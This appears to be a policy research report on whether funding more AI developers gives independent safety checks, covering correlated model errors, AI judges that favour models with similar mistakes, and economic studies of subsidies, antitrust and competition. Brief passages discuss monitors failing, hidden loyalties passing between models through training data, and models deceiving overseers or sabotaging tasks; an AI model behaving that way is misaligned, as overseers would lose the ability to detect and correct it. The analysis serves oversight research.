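A shared base model can make errors almost identical. Kim and colleagues compared two models from Meta, one of which appears to be an adaptation of the other's language model to handle images. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. A shared developer matters much less:

| Source | Same developer or model family | Different developers or families |
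|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face questions | Same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often | Baseline |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm questions | Same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often | Baseline |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of 0.40 | 0.38 |

Two newer papers find no clear benefit from using models from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error* could not distinguish same-family pairs of models from other pairs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

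How often models share errors seems to depend more on their accuracy than on who owns them. On the Helm questions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, among 130 models, that the most capable ones made the most similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers with similar accuracy and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

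That weakens the case for subsidizing a second developer at the frontier, because its models may become more like the leader's as it catches up. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* is consistent with this, since it found a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. A weaker model may therefore be useful as a second opinion, even if it could not contain a stronger model.

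The trend that Kim and Goel found may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores how much programs written by different models fail on the same inputs, with zero meaning no more than chance. The score was 2.40 for a pair of weaker models and 0.80 for a pair of stronger ones, so the stronger pair's failures overlapped less but were still not independent.

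A government also cannot judge the diversity of AI models from company names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Before funding a developer because its model is different, a government should test the model against those it already has.

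### AI systems as inspectors

Forethought suggests that rival developers could examine a suspicious system. They would probably use their own AI to help. Goel and colleagues tested something similar by having nine models grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

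In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Meta model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and Meta's 51 per cent. A judge that makes the same mistake as the system it is inspecting will mark the mistake as correct. Rivals could still act as inspectors, but this favours inspectors with different models, human experts and tests with known answers.

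### From test questions to catastrophes

Shared mistakes on test questions are only indirect evidence about catastrophic failures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the whole path. A developer would lose control of a model only if the model acted harmfully and the developer's monitoring and security then failed. Two companies with very similar models could have very different security, so catastrophic failures at the two companies might be much less correlated than their models' test errors.

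They could also be more correlated. If every company relied on the same safety technique and it stopped working at a certain level of capability, all their systems might become dangerous at about the same time, regardless of how they scored on chemistry questions. Neither 0.42 nor 0.77 should therefore be used in the calculation for three developers. A more relevant test would give models from several companies the same opportunities to deceive their overseers or sabotage a task, and count how often all of them took one.

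### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers can also lose independence by training a model on another model's output. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers. They looked at questions that the smaller model had answered correctly but the larger one got wrong even after training on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers, the larger model got 42 per cent of these right, so it had picked up knowledge from the smaller one and could presumably pick up mistakes the same way.

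Some traits may pass from one model to another even when the training data seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. A hidden loyalty might spread in a similar way, and nobody would find it by reading the training data.

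Cloud and colleagues saw this in several models, including GPT-4o, but not when the teacher and student had different base models. The later paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If so, full training may not pass on such traits. The danger would then be greatest for a laboratory that uses LoRA to train an open-weight model on text from another version of the same model. A government could require developers that receive grants to disclose which models' output they train on.

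## Statistical studies of subsidies and industry concentration

The race and subsidy models rest on the assumption that government money can keep another developer in business. Economists have tested that assumption in shipbuilding, energy technology and general manufacturing. It is hard to tell what would have happened without the money, because governments often pay firms that were going to grow anyway or rescue firms that were already failing. Careful studies therefore compare subsidised firms with similar ones that narrowly missed getting a subsidy, or simulate the same industry without subsidies. Most measure patents, jobs or productivity rather than concentration. The best evidence on concentration comes from Chinese shipyards.

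### Chinese shipbuilding

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied China's attempt to become the world's largest shipbuilder. From about 2006, the central government and the coastal provinces offered cheap land and quick licences to new shipyards, cheap loans to yards that expanded, and cheap steel and export credit to yards that built ships. No one published the subsidy amounts, so they inferred them. They estimated production costs from data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, and also estimated the costs of opening and expanding a yard in China. They treated otherwise unexplained falls in Chinese costs during the policy as subsidies, then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies.

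Subsidies to the Chinese industry totaled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue over the same years.

| 2006–2013 | With subsidies | Without subsidies (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese yards that opened | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese yards that closed | 38 | 43 |
| Investment by Chinese yards (billion yuan) | 80 | 33 |
| China's share of the world market | 42% | 29% |
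| South Korea's share | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share | 20% | 23% |

The HHI for Chinese shipyards fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013. Some of that fall would have happened anyway. According to Barwick's slides for a talk at the University of Zurich, the index was 40 per cent lower with subsidies than without them. If that figure applies to 2013, the index would have been roughly 800 without subsidies. So a government can reduce concentration by paying firms to enter, at least in an industry that was not very concentrated to begin with.

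Entry subsidies were an expensive way to add shipyards. They cost 431 billion yuan and brought in about 80 additional yards, or 5.4 billion yuan (about $800 million) per additional yard. Almost half of the yards that opened would have opened without the subsidies.

Many of the new yards did not last. They were idle more often than older yards and less likely to invest. Ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 the government stopped approving new yards. From 2013 it published a "White List" of yards that got priority for subsidies and bank loans. By 2020 the number of active Chinese yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

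The additional firms also did not make the industry more independent of governments. About 70 per cent of China's extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. If each country is counted as a single competitor, the HHI is almost the same without the subsidies (29² + 48² + 23² = 3,674) as with them (42² + 39² + 20² = 3,685). Similarly, if a government subsidised many AI developers at home, the industry could look less concentrated even though the new developers all answered to that government.

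These figures depend on a simulation that overstates the subsidies and their effects if Chinese yards became cheaper to run for reasons the model leaves out. But the rise in entry closely matches the dates of the policy, and China gained more than 30 new yards a year during the boom, while Japan and South Korea each gained only about one a year.

### Small grants to young firms

Grants to small firms allow a more direct comparison. The US Department of Energy funds research by such firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), and its officials rank the applicants. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the funding cut-off with firms just below it. These firms should be nearly alike apart from the grant, so later differences between them are probably due to the money. The rankings cover 1995 to 2013,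 according to a report Howell wrote for the department (Howell, 2019).

The first grant is small, $150,000 in recent years. In an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell found that it nearly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. Winners also had more patents and revenue and were more likely to survive. The effects were stronger for firms that had trouble raising money.

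Winners could then apply for a larger, second-phase grant, which had almost no measurable effect. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that almost 40 per cent of first-phase winners did not apply for it. She also found signs of adverse selection, meaning that the firms that applied tended to be the weaker ones. A public fund for AI developers could have the same problem if its conditions are strict, because developers with private offers can turn down the public money.

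The European Union has a similar programme, the SME Instrument, for small and medium-sized enterprises. In *The effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri and colleagues also compared firms on either side of its cut-off and found broad benefits. They also found that the grants led to more new firms in the regions and sectors that received them. Firms that received only a "quality stamp", an official statement that their proposal was good, did no better afterwards. The benefits came from the money, so a government is unlikely to create a competitor just by endorsing one.

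These grant studies do not directly measure market structure. Howell found that a grant helps the winner compared with the firm ranked just below it, but part of the winner's gain could come at the loser's expense. If both firms want money from the same venture capital fund, a grant can determine which one survives without changing the number of surviving firms.

### Which firms put the money to use

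Large firms will often take subsidies for things they would have done anyway. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied British aid to manufacturers in poorer regions. European rules determine which areas qualify and how much of an investment the government may pay for. When the rules changed, some areas became eligible for more or less aid for reasons unrelated to their own recent prospects, and Criscuolo and colleagues used those changes to isolate the effect of the aid.

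Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 per cent. All of the increase came from small firms, while large firms accepted the money without expanding. The evidence on new competitors is less clear, because a 2016 version of the study, *The causal effects of an industrial policy*, reported a net increase in new plants, but the abstract of the published version mentions gains in investment and employment only for existing firms.

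Neither version measured concentration, but growth among small firms should reduce it slightly. For example, if one firm has 60 per cent of a market and four others have 10 per cent each, the HHI is 4,000. If the four small firms then grow by 10 per cent and the large one doesn't, the HHI falls to about 3,780.

The British scheme also had rules to stop subsidised firms from taking business from their neighbours. According to What Works Growth's *Area based initiatives*, firms had to pay 65 per cent of a project's cost themselves and sell mainly to national or international markets. Such rules protect a local economy, but they wouldn't protect other AI developers, which compete for the same customers around the world.

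In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) asked whether spreading support over many firms helps. They tracked the productivity of medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, excluding firms that were foreign-owned or mostly state-owned. To measure how widely subsidies were spread within an industry, they calculated a Herfindahl index of firms' shares of the money and subtracted it from 1. The score is 0 if one firm gets everything, 0.9 if ten firms get equal amounts, and close to 1 if a great many do. They left out each firm's own subsidy when calculating its score, so that a government's habit of favouring successful firms would not distort the result.

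Productivity was about 3.9 per cent higher with a score of 1 than with a score of 0. The estimate roughly tripled when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to subsidies for young firms, but it did not rise when they gave more weight to subsidies for large ones. The correlation does not prove that spreading subsidies raises productivity, because city governments that spread them widely may also be better run in other ways, and a government can only spread money over many firms where many firms already exist.

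The study also measured productivity, not whether competitors entered or survived. Its connection to concentration comes from its theory. Aghion and colleagues argue that two capable firms will often specialise in different products to avoid competing. Support available to both can draw them into the same field, where each has to improve to get ahead of the other. Support for only one would not have this effect. If a government funds a single AI laboratory, that laboratory might therefore specialise where it faces little competition, such as in models for the national language, instead of challenging the leaders.

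Aghion and colleagues see faster improvement under competition as the main benefit of spreading subsidies, whereas in the race models it is the danger.

### Choosing recipients and deciding when to stop

The shipyard study measures success partly by the rate of return, the extra lifetime profit that Chinese yards earned for each yuan of subsidy. For the whole policy it was only 18 per cent. Used alone, entry subsidies would have returned 32 per cent, production subsidies 50 per cent and investment subsidies 74 per cent. Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost yards, whereas efficient yards received most of the production and investment subsidies.

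Barwick and colleagues simulated giving production and investment subsidies after 2013 only to the 56 yards with the highest expected profits. The return was 71 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when every yard received them. The government's actual list included only 31 of those yards and favoured state-owned firms. Subsidising only a few firms can entrench them. Barwick and colleagues note that South Korea's support for heavy industry in the late 1970s helped a few large conglomerates to dominate.

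In the simulations in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, by Barwick and colleagues, temporary support returned 55 per cent and permanent support 47 per cent. Temporary support for productive shipyards alone returned 75 per cent. The best length was between three and five years. But these policies do well partly because they keep weak firms out and let them fail sooner. Someone who wants more independent AI developers for safety may prefer a less profitable industry with more firms. In a Cato Institute brief with the same title, Barwick and colleagues considered paying firms to enter and consolidating the industry later, and found that the gain in profits was tiny compared with the cost. Consolidation would also defeat the safety proposal's aim of having more independent developers.

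Timing also made a large difference. With the same total budget, subsidies returned 70 per cent during the slump of 2009 to 2013 and 38 per cent during the boom of 2006 to 2008. During the boom, yards were already busy and could expand only at high cost, and the subsidies attracted weaker firms. China in fact spent 90 per cent of its subsidies during the boom. AI is in a boom now, with developers competing for the same chips and researchers, so a government would pay a high price for each new developer. Waiting for a slump would be cheaper, but it conflicts with Forethought's argument that support must come before the leader pulls too far ahead.

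A government can also select firms by inviting them to propose their own projects. The US Air Force ran two kinds of SBIR competition at the same time, one for technologies it specified and one open to firms' own proposals. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared winners and losers near the cut-off in both and found that awards in the open competitions led to more defence contracts outside the grant programme. Such contracts can provide a second source with income after the grant ends.

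### Fixed costs and the number of firms a market can support

A standard model of competition helps explain why some subsidised firms disappear. Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, each year, and N identical firms each decide how much to produce. Each firm has sales of S/N and keeps 1/N of them as profit before fixed costs, which are the costs it must pay however much it sells. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore S/N². If each firm has fixed costs of F a year, the market can support √(S/F) firms.

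With $100 billion of sales and fixed costs of $4 billion per firm, the market can support five firms. If a government pays for a sixth, each firm earns only $2.8 billion before fixed costs, which is $1.2 billion too little to cover them. If the government covers only the newcomer's loss, the other five lose money until one of them leaves and the market is back to five. The firm that leaves might be more independent than the newcomer. To keep all six, the government would have to cover every firm's shortfall, about $7.3 billion a year in total, for as long as sales and costs stayed the same. Having six firms instead of five would lower the HHI from 2,000 to 1,667.

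A single payment is enough only if the main cost comes once. A shipyard, once built, can stay open as long as its income covers its running costs, which is why some of China's new yards outlived the entry subsidies. But the yards still had to pay for managers, maintenance and rent when they had no orders. Barwick and colleagues calculate that without these fixed costs, the return on the whole policy would have been 25 per cent instead of 18.

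Frontier AI developers must keep paying for new training runs because a model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. A grant for one training run gives a new developer a competitive model for a while, but the developer must then pay for the next run. The leaders can also raise that cost by training larger models. In the example above, if fixed costs rise from $4 billion to $6.25 billion, the market can support only four firms, and a subsidy of a fixed amount no longer keeps the fifth in business.

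A subsidy could have a lasting effect if training one model made the next much cheaper. Barwick and colleagues found no such learning from experience in Chinese shipyards, where the technology was mature. It is more likely in AI, because developers keep their software, data and experienced staff between training runs. But rivals also learn from their own runs, so falling costs would not necessarily help a subsidized developer catch up.

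### From small grants to training runs

A $1 billion training run costs as much as about 6,700 of the first-phase grants Howell studied. Her results are still relevant because the Department of Energy gave young firms only enough money to continue until private investors took over. A government might do the same for AI researchers who have a promising method but no money to test it.

Howell treats later venture capital as a good result. That makes sense for an energy start-up, but an AI start-up might lose its independence by raising such investment. If it needs billions, it may have to get them from a cloud company, as OpenAI did from Microsoft, and would then share an owner or supplier with its rivals. To avoid this, the government would have to keep funding the developer or restrict it to investors with no stake in its competitors.

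Subsidies in Chinese shipbuilding came to about $800 million for each additional yard, which is closer to what a frontier AI developer requires. But ships are fairly standard products, so a small yard can sell a few at the world price. An AI developer whose model is clearly worse than the leader's may find few customers at any price that covers its costs. Subsidies probably work less well for frontier developers than for shipyards, unless the government also guarantees purchases, as some governments have done for aircraft and space launches.

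Researchers can't repeat Howell's comparison at the frontier, because there are too few developers to compare those just above a cut-off with those just below it. They could do it with smaller AI firms that apply for public computing time. A government could rank the applicants, fund those above a fixed line, and follow both groups for five years. It should record whether each firm survives, who owns it, which cloud it uses and whose base model it builds on. Researchers would also need to study competing firms that never applied, to find out whether the subsidised firms added to the industry or only replaced others.

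## Statistical studies of antitrust and regulation and their effect on concentration

A subsidy keeps a developer in business by paying its costs, while competition policy tries to remove the obstacles that other firms create, at little expense to taxpayers. Most statistical studies of competition policies count patents, jobs or new firms, and few measure market shares. Economists have learned most from the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly run by AT&T, because the government tried two remedies on it. In 1956 the government made Bell license its patents, and in 1984 it split the company up.

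### Free patents in 1956

Bell controlled nearly every stage of the telephone business. Its local companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. In 1949 the Department of Justice sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing firms. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's laboratories for military research, lobbied against a split, and the case ended in a milder settlement that required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

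*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other companies used the Bell patents that an antitrust settlement made free to license. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers compared about 4,500 Bell patents with 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields with equal numbers of citations before the lawsuit. Between 1955, when companies could already expect the settlement, and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 per cent more often than they otherwise would have. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and citations by everyone else by about 6 per cent. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more, which suggests that the free licences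 caused the increase.

Almost none of the increase came in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about, even though that industry accounted for 42 per cent of the patents. A newcomer could now legally make a telephone to Bell's design but could hardly sell one, because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anybody else's telephones. Bell had no such control over customers in other industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry to start.

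Forethought's suggestion that a leading AI developer should have to sell model weights to its rivals could have just as uneven an effect. Companies could use the weights to build products for hospitals or law firms, but they would find it harder to become frontier developers if the leader also owned the cloud service through which most businesses buy AI.

The study has two main weaknesses. It relies on patent citations, which do not show whether any market became less concentrated. The settlement also gave newcomers free patents while keeping Bell out of the industries where invention then grew, so the study cannot show how much it mattered that newcomers there knew Bell would not compete with them. An AI developer that had to license its weights could still enter its customers' markets unless a regulator forbade it.

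Bell also maintained its research spending after the settlement, partly because regulators set its prices to give it a return on its investments. AI developers have no such protection, so forced licensing could discourage their research more, which would hurt innovation but might slow a race among them.

### The break-up of 1984

The Department of Justice sued Bell again in 1974 on much the same grounds. Under a settlement that took effect in January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. These firms had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not make equipment, so they no longer had a reason to favour Western Electric.

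This time the equipment market opened up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment in the United States rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Those shares give a rough estimate of concentration among the Bell companies' suppliers. Western Electric alone contributed 92² = 8,464 points to the HHI in 1982. In 1986 it contributed 58² = 3,364, and the other suppliers together added at most 42² = 1,764. The index therefore fell from about 8,500 to between 3,364 and 5,128. Concentration roughly halved after the break-up but stayed far above the American agencies' threshold of 1,800. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so some of the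 fall might have happened without the break-up.

In their main analysis, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technical fields where Bell had been active with patenting in closely related fields where it had not. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 31 per cent. Bell and its successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's earlier patenting record. Other companies more than made up for this shortfall, which equalled 24 per cent of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981.

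About half of the increase came from companies that already held patents in the same narrow field, and only 37 per cent from companies that had never patented before. The break-up worked partly because capable firms were waiting for a chance to sell. In frontier AI, such firms would also need enough money for a training run, which few have.

Inventors also tried a wider range of ideas. The number of technical subcategories with at least one new patent grew by 7 per cent more in Bell's fields than in the comparison fields. This gives some support to Bengio's view that several laboratories explore more approaches than a single laboratory does. It does not show that their products fail in different ways, and in the tests of language models described earlier, models from different companies often made the same mistakes.

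Five years after the break-up, the president of Bell Laboratories, Ian Ross, estimated that it was turning ideas into products about 30 per cent faster, and he described a greater sense of urgency among the staff. This is one manager's impression, but it fits the race models' predictions about how firms react to competition, and it counts somewhat against the safety proposal. Faster progress in fibre optics endangered nobody, but a frontier AI developer might achieve the same speed-up by shortening its safety tests.

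The study's main weakness is that it covers only one company, during a period when several laws were changing. Software became easier to patent in 1981, for example, and a specialised patent court opened in 1982. Leaving out software and data patents lowers the estimate from 19 to 16 per cent, so these patents do not explain most of the effect. Watzinger and Schnitzer also examined the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and found a 15 per cent rise in oil-related patents. This similar result makes the finding more convincing, but the evidence still covers only two break-ups.

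Splitting a company is also a drastic step. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), which discusses the Bell research, warns that the costs can be enormous, which it says is why competition law often relies on rules of conduct. One example is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bans certain practices by large platforms. However, the American telephone regulator had tried rules of conduct on Bell for more than 60 years before the break-up.

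The 1974 lawsuit took almost ten years to split up Bell. Forethought expects that a leading AI project could pull far ahead once AI does AI research. If so, a case that took this long would probably end too late to prevent it. The Department of Defense opposed splitting the company in both Bell cases, and an AI developer with large military contracts could expect similar support.

### Ordinary antitrust cases

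*Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) examines more typical cases than the Bell cases, which are famous because they are unusual. The researchers read summaries of all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Department of Justice brought between 1971 and 2018, most of which concerned firms that rigged bids, fixed prices or divided up markets. Their statistical analysis used 470 local cases in industries that serve nearby customers, and compared each industry in the state with the lawsuit to the same industry in other states. If the department sued waste collectors in Louisiana, for instance, the researchers used waste collectors in other states to estimate what would have happened without the lawsuit.

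Employment in the affected industries rose by 5.4 per cent and business formation by 4.1 per cent, and the effects lasted for many years. Economic theory does not clearly predict more new businesses, because a cartel's high prices can attract competitors, and ending the cartel removes that incentive. But established firms can also keep newcomers out. In a 1996 case, two waste companies had signed contracts with their customers that made it slow and expensive for a newcomer to build up a business. Long exclusive contracts between AI developers and large customers could have the same effect.

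The change in concentration was probably small. The number of workplaces in the affected industries rose by 2.9 per cent. If the number of equally sized firms rose by as much, an HHI of 3,000 would fall to about 2,915.

Babina and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply to companies that dominate a whole country, because there is no unaffected state to use as a comparison. The Justice Department also chooses which cases to bring, and presumably starts with the strongest, so additional lawsuits might achieve less. Both limits matter for AI, where a handful of developers each sell the same models everywhere. The law against collusion may also hinder safety by discouraging developers from agreeing to slow down.

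### Acquisitions that remove a rival

A dominant firm can also buy a potential competitor and shut down its work. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this in the pharmaceutical industry, where researchers can follow a drug project from one owner to the next. One of their examples is Questcor, which sold the only American drug of its type for a rare form of infant seizure. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a competing drug and did not develop it.

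The study covered more than 16,000 drug projects. It counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of condition in the same way as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects. Overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue after the purchase than purchased projects that did not overlap. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents were far from expiring, where a new rival would cost the buyer most.

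Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year. Purchases of overlapping projects were unusually common just below the price at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities.

The researchers found no sign that overlapping projects were in decline before the sale, which suggests that buyers were not simply picking projects that were already failing. Buyers also did not seem to want the inventors, since only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer. The researchers are less sure that society loses overall, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start small ones. A strict ban on acquisitions could therefore lead to fewer start-ups.

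The purchase of a frontier developer would be far too large for antitrust authorities to miss. They are more likely to miss purchases of small companies with unusual methods, which are also the most likely to produce systems that fail differently from the leader's. But shelving an acquired project is not always bad for safety. If a leading developer bought a reckless rival and closed it, the remaining developers would have one fewer competitor to race against.

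There is some evidence that merger control affects concentration as well as individual projects. Babina and colleagues cite Affeldt and colleagues (2021), who found that markets where authorities had been stricter about mergers tended to be less concentrated, though this is a correlation and the markets may differ in other ways. Babina and colleagues also cite Wollmann (2019), who found that mergers just under the legal size thresholds became much more common after the United States relaxed its rules.

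### When regulation raises concentration

Regulation can also make an industry more concentrated, because the cost of complying often depends little on a company's size. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year for testing, audits and legal advice. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. The smaller company may have to close or sell itself to a larger one.

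The effect on frontier developers would probably be much smaller. If each has fixed costs of $4 billion a year, as in the earlier example, the law adds half a per cent to them. Training costs are a far greater barrier than compliance costs, unless the law also delays releases for a long time. A common rule on safety could therefore drive out many small AI companies without much changing who holds the most dangerous systems.

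Governments can exempt small developers, but the definition of small matters. If the exemption covered companies with revenue below $500 million, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales and take on $20 million in costs. Some companies would try to stay under the threshold, as drug companies seem to do when they price acquisitions. A revenue test could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that had a very capable model but no customers yet.

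An exemption based on the computing power used for training is more closely tied to the danger, but it gives no relief to a new frontier developer, the kind of company the safety proposal is meant to support. The government could instead apply the rules to that developer in full and pay the $20 million itself. This would cost little compared with a training run and would be safer than an exemption.

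Price regulation can also raise concentration. Watzinger and Schnitzer explain that strict limits on local telephone charges may have given Bell a reason to push competitors out of equipment and long-distance calls, where it could earn more. William Baxter, the official who pursued the second Bell case, believed that regulation creates such incentives. An AI developer that had to sell access to its models at a low fixed price might similarly favour its own products, for example by giving outside customers slower service. A regulator would therefore need to police the quality of access as well as the price.

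### Which obstacle each remedy removes

If cloud companies refuse to rent chips to a start-up that wants to train a frontier model, an access rule can help. If they rent it chips but steer their business customers towards their own models, the start-up faces the problem that telephone makers had after 1956, and separating the cloud business from the AI business may be the only lasting solution. If the leading developer offers to buy the start-up, merger control can keep it independent. But none of these remedies provides the $1 billion it needs for the training run.

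Opening a market can attract private investment. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System rose from about 4 per cent of sales to about 6 per cent around the time of the break-up. But unlike a telephone maker, which could start small, a frontier AI developer must spend heavily before it has anything to sell.

In the earlier example, a market with $100 billion in sales and fixed costs of $4 billion a year for each firm can support five developers of equal size. A merger ban could prevent a fall from five developers to four, but it could not sustain a sixth because it changes neither sales nor costs. An access rule could make room for a sixth if it lowered each developer's fixed costs to less than about $2.8 billion a year, for instance by giving all of them cheaper use of the same computers. The six developers would then be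 somewhat less independent because they would share a supplier.

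## Statistical studies of competition and safety in other industries

Most of the race models predict that if a government succeeded in bringing in new AI developers, the industry would become more dangerous. Economists have studied how competition affects safety in other industries with data on accidents, cheating or risks. Conduct got worse with more competition in some of these industries but not in others, so the implications for AI depend on which of them it resembles.

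### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test cars' emissions. Because the state fixes the price of a test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere), these businesses can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

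Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

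Two comparisons make it likely that competition caused the leniency. Some stations test only the vehicles of the city, university or utility that runs them, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer before the test, but the computer will show that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for models from 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer models. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but barely changed the rate for newer cars.

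A slightly stricter test seems to have removed nearly all the harm from competition. Audits had not removed it, although the state audited every station at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences. If AI safety tests were similarly hard to cheat, the number of developers might matter much less.

New stations responded most strongly to rivals. Bennett and colleagues estimate that they were stricter than established stations when they had few neighbours but more lenient when they had five or more. New stations also badly needed customers, since 40 per cent of them closed within a year. A grant could relieve this kind of pressure on a new AI developer if it covered the developer's costs for several years, but not if it was so small that the developer still depended on quick sales.

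The closest equivalents to the testing stations in AI are companies that evaluate models for the developers who hire them. If developers can choose among many evaluators, the lenient ones may get the work. A government could prevent this by assigning the evaluators. Carmakers have also cheated on emissions, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition among them to more cheating.

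### Races between structural biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. They upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether racing leads to worse science. They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, assuming that promising proteins attract more teams.

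Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, which suggests that the gap is not mainly due to promising proteins being harder to study.

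A second comparison involves groups that are more like a public developer. Governments fund "structural genomics" groups to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to race. The two kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality on unpromising proteins, but the other laboratories did worse on promising ones. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved a little over four months.

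This is encouraging evidence that a public laboratory can stay careful when others are racing. However, the groups did not have to keep up with the fastest laboratories, whereas a public AI developer would have to if it were to act as a check on them. The study also does not cover whether the groups' presence made other scientists more careful.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that this was unlikely. The first group said they would finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 per cent lower, but scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. A larger survey found similar effects in most of the other sciences it covered.

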